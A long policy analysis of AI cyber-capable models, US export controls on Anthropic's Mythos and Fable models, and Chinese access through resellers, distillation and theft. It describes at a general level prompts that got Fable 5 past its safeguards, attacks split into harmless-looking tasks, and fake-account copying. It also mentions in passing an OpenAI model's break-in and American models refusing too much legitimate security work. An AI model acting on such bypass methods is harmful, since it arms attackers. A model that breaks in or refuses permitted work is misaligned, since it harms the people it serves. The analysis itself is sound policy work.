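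The lead from an unreleased model helps American defenders only if someone uses the model to repair software. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview while the public did not, so they could use the months before a wider release to fix flaws. Keeping a model inside the company that built it nominally extends the lead, but it doesn't make banks and power grids safer unless the company shares the flaws it finds.

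China may have stronger private models too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise. The Chinese company Moonshot has described one such model. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed security-related material from its training to weaken its hacking ability. The removal made only a modest difference. The version that anyone can download solved 81.0% of the exploit tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

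Outsiders may soon know even less. According to the ChinaTalk discussion, Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including unreleased ones. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment doubted that Beijing would impose wide restrictions, because openness has helped both Chinese companies and China's image abroad. Moonshot's November release supports that view so far. If Beijing did keep its best models at home, British and American testers would lose their main way of measuring the gap and might think the lead was growing while it was shrinking.

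### What does the time buy?

McGuire's argument depends on defenders repairing flaws during the lead. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November it listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count of the public entries by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, Garrity counted 217 flaws marked fixed, 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, and 193 that it had yet to report. Only about 4% of the reported flaws were therefore marked fixed after seven months.

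Human review is still the bottleneck. In October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, leaving the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received. He rejected 19 of them and judged six minor.

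But the ledger is a poor measure of what Glasswing has achieved. It covers only open-source projects, so it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. Nobody has published how many of these flaws the partners have fixed. Paid engineers at a large software company can probably patch its products faster than open-source volunteers can patch theirs, and the company's products matter a great deal to the banks and hospitals McGuire wants to protect.

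The open-source figures are also incomplete. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, twice the number that the ledger marks as fixed. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so some repairs may not appear for weeks. Garrity also warns that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, so some entries marked as duplicates may already be fixed. On the other hand, many users may not yet have installed the patches that the ledger counts.

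The rate at which defenders fix flaws matters, but nobody knows what it is. If, for illustration, they fix a constant share *r* of the remaining flaws each month, the share of the original flaws left after *t* months is (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Left after 7 months | Left after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 15% |
| 3% | 81% | 58% |

If defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, lengthening the lead from 7 months to 18 lets them fix another third of the original flaws, compared with less than a quarter at 3% a month. Fixing 10% a month for only 7 months also leaves fewer flaws than fixing 3% a month for 18. Funding maintainers and the installation of patches could therefore help more than an extra 11 months of lead, and it would not require slowing China down.

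The ledger implies a far lower rate than either of these. On 8 September it contained about 2,300 public entries that were not fixed, withdrawn or duplicates, and over the next eight weeks Anthropic marked only 15 more as fixed. That is less than half a percent a month. At that rate, more than 90% would remain unfixed after 18 months. The real rate must be higher, for the reasons above, but there is no evidence that it is close to 10% for open-source software.

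The illustration also overstates the defenders' progress, because it assumes a fixed stock of flaws. Programmers keep writing new code, and stronger models find mistakes that earlier ones missed. If there are 100 flaws at the start, defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, and five new ones appear each month, the number falls towards 50 but never below it, however long the lead lasts. McGuire is right that the effort must be continuous, but this means that extra time brings smaller and smaller gains.

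A bank can fix most of its flaws and still be unsafe, because an attacker may need only one. If its systems contain ten flaws that would each let an attacker in, and each has a 48% chance of remaining after 7 months, it is almost certain that at least one will remain. After 18 months, when each has a 15% chance of remaining, the chance that at least one does is still 80%. Defenders can reduce the risk by fixing the most dangerous flaws first and by making it harder for an intruder to move between machines.

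Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws Anthropic's models found. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442. Private reporting may have worked as intended, or attackers may have had easier ways in. The second explanation fits what the NCSC reported on 24 November, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

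Refusing China the best American models does not prevent attacks like these, because the attackers already have what they need. Refusal can still delay an attack on a well-secured network by a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. Even a few months' delay is worthwhile if defenders use the time to find the weaknesses that such a model would exploit. They have to do this again for each new generation of models, and the delay helps less when flaws that the previous generation could exploit are still unfixed.

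Refusal harms Chinese defenders only temporarily, for the same reason. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from the day it announced the model, although Sheehan had expected a Chinese model on Mythos's level to go first to the government, then to chosen companies and only later to everyone. Since November, a Chinese bank has been able to run K3.1 Pro on its own computers without showing its code to an American company or asking Anthropic's permission, but a criminal who wants to rob the bank can run it too.

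## Can US export law control access to a model?

Anthropic turned down the Chinese request in April voluntarily, and another American company could accept a similar one. In June 2026 the US government issued an export order on Anthropic's newest models. Export law fits the transfer of a model's weights fairly well, because a company can send weights abroad, but it fits remote access poorly, because the model stays on the developer's servers. No court has ruled on whether the government can apply the law to remote access.

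### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Sending a controlled item out of the United States is an export, whether it is a crate of chips or an emailed blueprint.

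Technology can also count as exported without leaving the United States. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology or source code to a Chinese colleague who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, the regulations treat this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export".

A deemed export requires a "release", meaning the foreign person must see the technology itself. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that neither briefly seeing an item nor the mere possibility of access to it is necessarily a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can hardly read. Giving a foreign employee in California a controlled program in that form is therefore not a deemed export.

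BIS has long treated access to cloud software as a service that these rules don't cover. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that are still on the bureau's website. In the bureau's view, letting a foreigner use software on a distant server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Remote access to an AI model works the same way, since the developer keeps the weights.

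BIS can impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule by sending a single company an is-informed letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect at once, without a public comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

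### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards, went on general sale, while only a small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos 5. Three days later, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, signed by commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that this covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone.

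Nolan (2026) collected press reports on how a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials on 11 June. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly issued the order when Anthropic refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company was given 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a threat.

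An official gave another reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This is also an argument for buying time, but on a much shorter schedule than McGuire's.

Anthropic thought the danger was slight. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that Amazon's method had led the model to identify several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic was judging its own product, but these results are hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable.

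The evidence that China was involved is weaker. The news site Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not give the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) also mentions that officials were concerned about the China ties of a partner, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company.

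On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use the model again. Semafor reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions. The letter kept the controls on Fable 5. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners it had named to the government, which had requested this but not ordered it.

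A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and prompt notice of serious ways around their safeguards.

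### The two grounds in the letter

Lutnick's first legal basis was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A model that finds zero-days is a reasonable candidate for such controls. But the section also requires the department to consult other agencies and give public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had done so.

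According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, because is-informed letters do not follow the same process as licences. This answer describes how BIS normally handles the letters, but does not explain why a letter that relies on section 4817 could skip the steps in that section. Kessler also denied that the order was a reaction to Jassy's call, and said the government had made its own assessment of the risks.

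The second ground was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported abilities provide a factual basis for finding such a risk, but they know of no precedent for applying the section to every foreigner. The letter gave no reason why a Canadian programmer, for example, would pose such a risk.

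An order against Chinese users alone would fit section 744.22 much better, though not perfectly. The section concerns military intelligence, but the reporting route that Cary and Del Rosso traced ends at the MSS, a civilian service. The government would have to argue that the Chinese army might benefit too. It could point to QTFY, the hacking group whose company sold services to both the MSS and the army.

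### Is an answer from a model an export?

Even a letter limited to China would apply only if something was exported. The Harvard essay mainly objects that a user of Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code, so calling the exchange a release is "a considerable stretch". If there was no release, Commerce had no authority over foreign users inside the United States. The bureau's own cloud opinions raise a similar problem for its authority over users abroad. Mayer Brown adds that export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item.

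The government has not published a full legal defence, but lawyers outside government have outlined what one might contain. According to the Harvard essay, Commerce will probably argue that distillation makes access equivalent to a release, because a foreign lab could copy the technology a little at a time. Anthropic has often warned of this itself, so the company would find the argument awkward to contest in court.

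The essay replies that engineers can also work backwards from object code to source code, with much effort, yet the regulations do not treat handing over object code as a deemed export. This reply is good for a foreign employee in California but weaker for a user in Shanghai, because the exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States. Sending controlled object code abroad is still an export. The copying argument also supports a narrower control than the government needed. It might justify requiring a licence for a customer who collects millions of answers, but hardly for a hospital that asks a few hundred questions.

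Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, offers a better theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He suggests that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and a model's answer could contain the information needed to develop or use them. If Mythos 5 writes such an answer for someone in Shanghai, that information does leave the country. If the model's filters cannot reliably block such answers, the government could then defend a ban on all access as a precaution.

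The theory is weak in two places, because the letter named the models without mentioning their answers, and BIS's position is that potential access is not a release. The need for a precaution also depends on how well the safeguards work, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about. Most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with hacking, but a Chinese security contractor with unrestricted access to Mythos 5 might regularly ask for exploits. The theory is therefore strongest for the kind of sharing that American officials fear most.

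There is also a practical case for acting before the law is clear. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it simply because it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic took the first view in its defence in June, since other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The second view is easier to apply, and there is a serious argument for it. Nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

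The choice between these views matters more now than it did in June. On the first view, a control on Chinese use of Mythos 5 lost much of its purpose when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, while a control on GPT-6.2 Astra would still keep something from China. On the second, both models remain candidates for control, even if the Chinese recipient can download a rival to Mythos 5. However good the reasons for a control, the government still needs legal authority to impose it.

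Other legal routes also have problems. Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the government might try to apply sanctions law to Chinese users of a model. But those sanctions depend on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which forbids controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also list models above a certain level of ability in its holding category for new technologies. Developers would then know which models were covered, but a listing would not settle whether remote use is an export.

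### Weights are the easier case

If OpenAI copied the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra to a server in Beijing, it would be sending the technology itself. Rozenshtein says weights fit export law most clearly. Letting a Chinese employee in San Francisco handle them directly would probably count as a release under export law, as the Harvard essay accepts.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export control on the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. Lawyers describe its current status differently. The Harvard essay treats the rule as gone, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also describes the control on weights as unenforced. In practice, Commerce applies no general licence requirement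 to the weights of a model like Mythos 5. McGuire remarked on ChinaTalk that the administration that declined to enforce the earlier control had now introduced its own.

| What a company might share | Does it fit export law? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Commerce does not enforce the 2025 rule, but could send a company a letter |
| Remote access | Doubtful, because the model stays where it is | Commerce has withdrawn the June order; a bill to cover remote access is pending |
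| Exploits and reports on flaws | Partly: the information leaves the country, but may not be controlled technology | Commerce has not said how the rules apply to a model's answers |
| Public patches | No, because the regulations exempt widely disseminated software | Anyone can download them |

The third row shows why a law based on the movement of information is a poor guide to how dangerous each form of sharing is. If Anthropic scanned a Chinese bank's software and sent the bank a report, technical information would cross the border, so the report looks more like an export than an account on Mythos 5 does, even though the account would give the bank far more ability.

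### What has changed since June

A bill already before Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress), would add remote access to the activities that Commerce may control. According to BillTrack50, the bill covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if that use poses a serious risk to national security. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. No Senate vote had been reported by early December. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

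Critics of the June order argue that Congress would hardly need the bill if Commerce already had the power it grants. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025), the sponsors of the Senate version partly support this argument by noting that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access. But legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about an existing power, and courts are wary of inferring much from a bill that has not passed. The bill also would not control any AI model by itself, because Commerce would still have to make the model a controlled item.

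The department's main new rule on remote access concerns chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and it took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) says it closes a loophole that let Chinese companies use chips over the internet that they were not allowed to buy.

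This rule has a stronger legal basis than the June order because the chips are physical goods shipped to a data centre abroad, and BIS can attach conditions to their use. The same method does not work for a model that runs on servers in Virginia. The rule may slow the training of Chinese models, as McGuire wanted, but it does not stop a Chinese bank from using Mythos 5.

The courts have not settled the question either. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawsuits and has developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that it went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week later. No ruling had been reported by early December, and there may never be one, because courts usually decline to judge an order that is no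 longer in effect. Legion could argue that the government might issue a similar order again.

Kessler's testimony would help with that argument. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Cooperation is voluntary, but a developer that declines now has to consider what happened to Anthropic. Kessler also expected public rules for the whole industry, telling the committee "I think that's going to happen", as Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. By early December, Commerce had issued no such rules for access to models.

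An American developer might therefore be within its rights to offer a Chinese bank a supervised scan, but it would be unwise to begin without asking the US government. BIS can send a letter in an afternoon, while a court might take months to decide whether the letter was lawful. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the June letter threatened criminal charges. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening.

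### Allies and foreign staff lost access too

The order had little direct effect on China, because Anthropic already barred people in China from using its products. Most of the foreigners who lost access lived in friendly countries or worked for American companies.

The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos. Anthropic offered it access in early June, but the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Foreign security teams and government institutes that test models for safety also lost access. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain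 had been using Fable 5. The exemption of 26 June did not help them because it covered only American institutions.

Some European politicians concluded that Washington could cut their countries off whenever it liked. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that this misreads the order, which may have come from a real security concern, whether or not it was wise, and was not aimed at Europe. That is probably right about the motive, but a hospital that loses its software is harmed just as much when the harm is unintended.

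Singapore reacted more calmly. In a written answer to Parliament on 7 July, its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), accepted that the most advanced models help with research and cybersecurity, but said these uses make up a small part of Singapore's demand for AI. The ministry expects export controls and geopolitics to keep affecting access, and plans to make the most of the models it can get and to buy from several providers. The November rule has since required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

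Buying from several providers can mean buying from China, as five Democratic senators pointed out in August in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026). They wrote that the share price of a Chinese AI lab on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the order, but they do not show that the order caused the rise. They also mention a company that used a Chinese model to help investigate a break-in by an OpenAI model, because American models refused too much of the work. Those refusals came from safeguards rather than export law, but a customer who needs a dependable tool may not care about the difference. The senators want Congress to write public standards into law.

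In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, sees an old dilemma in controlling access to a model. He recalls that strict American controls on night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption encouraged other countries to develop substitutes, while loose controls let the technology reach China and Russia through careless sellers or smugglers. Reinsch offers no solution beyond advancing faster than one's rivals.

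The rule on foreign staff also hindered the repair the government was demanding. Many people who build American models are not American, and Rozenshtein warned that restricting their access might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic's foreign employees had no access to the models for two weeks while the company worked on the new filter.

A rule that applied only to Chinese users would have avoided most of this harm, but Anthropic would still have needed a reliable way to tell which customers were Chinese.

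## Can companies keep Chinese users out in practice?

Anthropic barred customers in China well before Mythos existed, but Chinese programmers used its Claude models anyway. The barriers around its most capable models seem to have held better. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable abuse Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one case, of distillation, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. But Anthropic can report only what it notices, and there was less to notice because Fable had been on sale for about two months and only selected organisations could use Mythos.

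### Countries, owners and identities

The simplest control is to refuse anyone who appears to be in China. This stops casual users and companies that obey the rules, but misses users in China who appear to be elsewhere. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told a congressional commission in April 2026 that Beijing also blocks American AI services (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). Despite both blocks, ChinaTalk describes Chinese programmers as fans of Claude Code, although some people in China call Claude the "anti-China AI". Nobody has published an official count of Claude's users in China.

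In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the company's location-based ban to any organisation controlled by owners in a country it doesn't serve, wherever that organisation operates. This includes any firm more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its employees would prefer, and that a subsidiary abroad faces the same pressure. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the ban could affect.

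The rule prevents a Chinese company's Singapore office from openly signing a contract with Anthropic. It is harder to enforce when Anthropic doesn't know who owns a customer, or when the customer buys through a cloud provider. In July 2026, ten months after the ban, the Financial Times reported that several Chinese companies were still using Claude. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) cites sources who claim that one of them was the payments company Ant. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* also names ByteDance, and says Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing accounts. Supporters of Chinese access might want to help a large payments company like Ant defend its systems. But the reports concern Anthropic's ordinary models, not Mythos.

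Identity checks deter people who won't give a name and make it more expensive to open accounts in bulk, but they cover only the person who opens the account, not the customers that person resells to. In The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, someone who works in an ordinary Beijing office building says that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) repeats a South Korean newspaper's figure of tens of thousands of such sellers across China. The size of the trade is uncertain, because one building in a technology district is a poor sample and IANS gives no basis for the national figure. Some resellers also operate through foreign companies, which weakens the ownership rule.

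A reseller can read everything a customer sends to the model and gets back. A bank that is careful with its code would therefore avoid resold access, but a less careful company, or a hacker with nothing confidential to protect, might not mind. The ban may keep out cautious defenders more reliably than the people it is mainly meant to stop.

A company without Chinese owners can still have ties to China through an investor, a supplier, a joint venture or an employee. Anthropic's published rule covers only control. According to *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy*, the June export order followed a dispute over Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that US officials alleged had ties to China. That account relies on unnamed people, and other reports traced the order to Amazon's warning about Fable 5, though both the dispute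 and the warning may have contributed. If officials object to ties looser than control, they would need to say which ones count, because many large Asian companies do some business with China.

### Vetting for security work

Security professionals need a model that refuses less, so developers give some of them special access. OpenAI began doing this in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. By April it was shifting effort from limiting what its models could do to verifying who used them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, far more than Anthropic had admitted to Glasswing.

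The programme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products. OpenAI offers two levels of approval and reserves its most specialised model for customers who pass a further review.

| Approval | Who can get it | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary customers | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Standard safeguards | No access |
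| Daybreak Red | Companies and similar organisations | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended work and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. For GPT-6 Cyber, they must also connect from approved internet addresses. Nationality is not among the published criteria, but a Chinese bank would fail earlier because OpenAI does not serve China.

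Vetting stops an attacker from hiding among ordinary customers, but it is weaker against someone who gets in through an approved organisation. In April 2026, at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. The incident is evidence of this weakness, but the article does not identify the group, connect it with China or describe what it did with the model.

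Each new member gives outsiders another possible way in. Suppose every organisation with access has a 1% chance each year of letting in an outsider, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year is 39%. With 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after its June expansion, it is 87%. The 1% is invented, but this growth in risk might explain why the White House reportedly resisted adding members in the spring, when Anthropic wanted 70 more.

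People can also get around access controls with stolen credentials. Anthropic reported that suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole one customer's key to Claude and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A list of approved network addresses, like the one for GPT-6 Cyber, would make a stolen key much less useful, though it would not stop an intruder who was already inside the customer's network.

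### Safeguards and monitoring

Safeguards in the public model apply to every user, including a customer in Beijing who buys access through a reseller, so they still offer some protection when checks on country and identity fail. They stop many direct requests for attacks, but they miss some deliberate attempts to trick the model, as well as tasks that look harmless on their own. Chinese state hackers used Claude in 2025 by giving it such tasks.

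Companies can catch some of this by examining many requests together. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Anthropic has built systems to detect patterns typical of distillation, such as coordinated activity across many accounts, and that it shares its findings with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups. By early April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*.

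Large numbers of accounts make these patterns harder to see. SecurityBrief Asia reports that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its copying with other customers' requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's AI laboratory, Qwen, had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April. That averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, or about 14 a day if spread over the whole period from 1 April to 24 June, when the accusation became public. A busy programmer might send that many. Monitoring also detects copying only after it has begun, and closing an account does not take back the answers it has already received.

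### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can distil a model without its weights, using only its answers to a large number of chosen questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely use this method to make smaller versions of their own models. The American complaint is that Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts to copy other companies' models without permission.

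Anthropic published its first detailed figures in February 2026, and The Next Web gives the count for each laboratory. A larger figure for Alibaba followed in September, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

| Date of accusation | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | About 24,000 across all three companies accused in February |
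| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Included above |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million | Included above |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million | No figure given |

The two Alibaba figures may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total. The number of exchanges is also only a rough guide to what a laboratory learned, because a short factual answer teaches a model much less than a long record of how Claude solved a programming problem.

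The US government has supported the general accusation. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the copying, which is different from ordering it.

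The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times by 25 June. The fullest rebuttal came from Tian Feng, who once headed a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" from competitors. Anthropic has a commercial interest in weakening these rivals, and it campaigns for export controls against China. But Tian's defence of distillation doesn't address the fake accounts, which are the more specific part of the charge.

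It is also unclear whether American law forbids this kind of copying. Lohn told the commission that existing laws on computer fraud, copyright and economic espionage may not cover it. A Senate bill introduced in April would go some way towards making it illegal, though Lohn doubted the bill was strong enough. Until Congress acts, a company's most reliable remedy is to close the accounts.

### What copied answers can teach a security model

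A laboratory can use Claude's answers to ordinary programming questions to teach its own model how to divide a long task into steps, choose tools, interpret errors and recognise when an approach isn't working. These skills also help with hacking, so the laboratory doesn't need to ask about attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, kept most of its hacking ability when Moonshot removed security material from its training. Claude's refusal to write exploits therefore gives little protection against a laboratory that copies its programming skills.

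Training on another model's answers can't transfer an ability that model lacks. The reported September campaign against Claude targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and even a perfect copy of Opus 4.6 would be far behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits. To go further, a laboratory can let its model practise on test machines, where a program checks whether each attack works, and train it on the successes. This takes chips and engineers but doesn't require answers from American models. Copied answers can still save time at the beginning by helping the model achieve its first successful attacks, which it needs for this training.

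A laboratory that copies a model by training on its answers also risks training on unreliable ones. According to Lohn, code that leaked from Anthropic in the spring included a routine meant to poison models that copied its product. A laboratory that trains on thousands of subtly wrong answers may not discover the damage until much later.

In April, Founder Park predicted, in ChinaTalk's translation, that laboratories behind the leaders would not be able to distil the best models once companies stopped offering them to the public. Anthropic found only one case of distillation on its newest models, which suggests that restricted access makes copying rarer. But Moonshot still caught up with Mythos 5 at attacking networks with basic protection, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how much Claude's answers contributed.

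### Stealing the model itself

Rules about customers do not stop someone from breaking into the developer and copying the model's weights. The thief could then run the model without safeguards or monitoring, limited only by the supply of chips. Lohn describes many American AI developers as relative upstarts that have little experience of sophisticated espionage and whose business depends on letting enormous numbers of people use their technology. Lohn's testimony describes China's motive and opportunity to steal a leading American model's weights, but cites no case in which it has done so.

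Lohn argues that restricting access gives China a stronger motive to steal American AI. China used to have limited reasons to do so, but the newest models offer an advantage in hacking. Chinese officials cannot try Mythos, so they would have to steal it to find out what it can do. On this argument, a supervised demonstration for Chinese officials might remove one reason for theft, though it would also show them how much they could gain from stealing the model.

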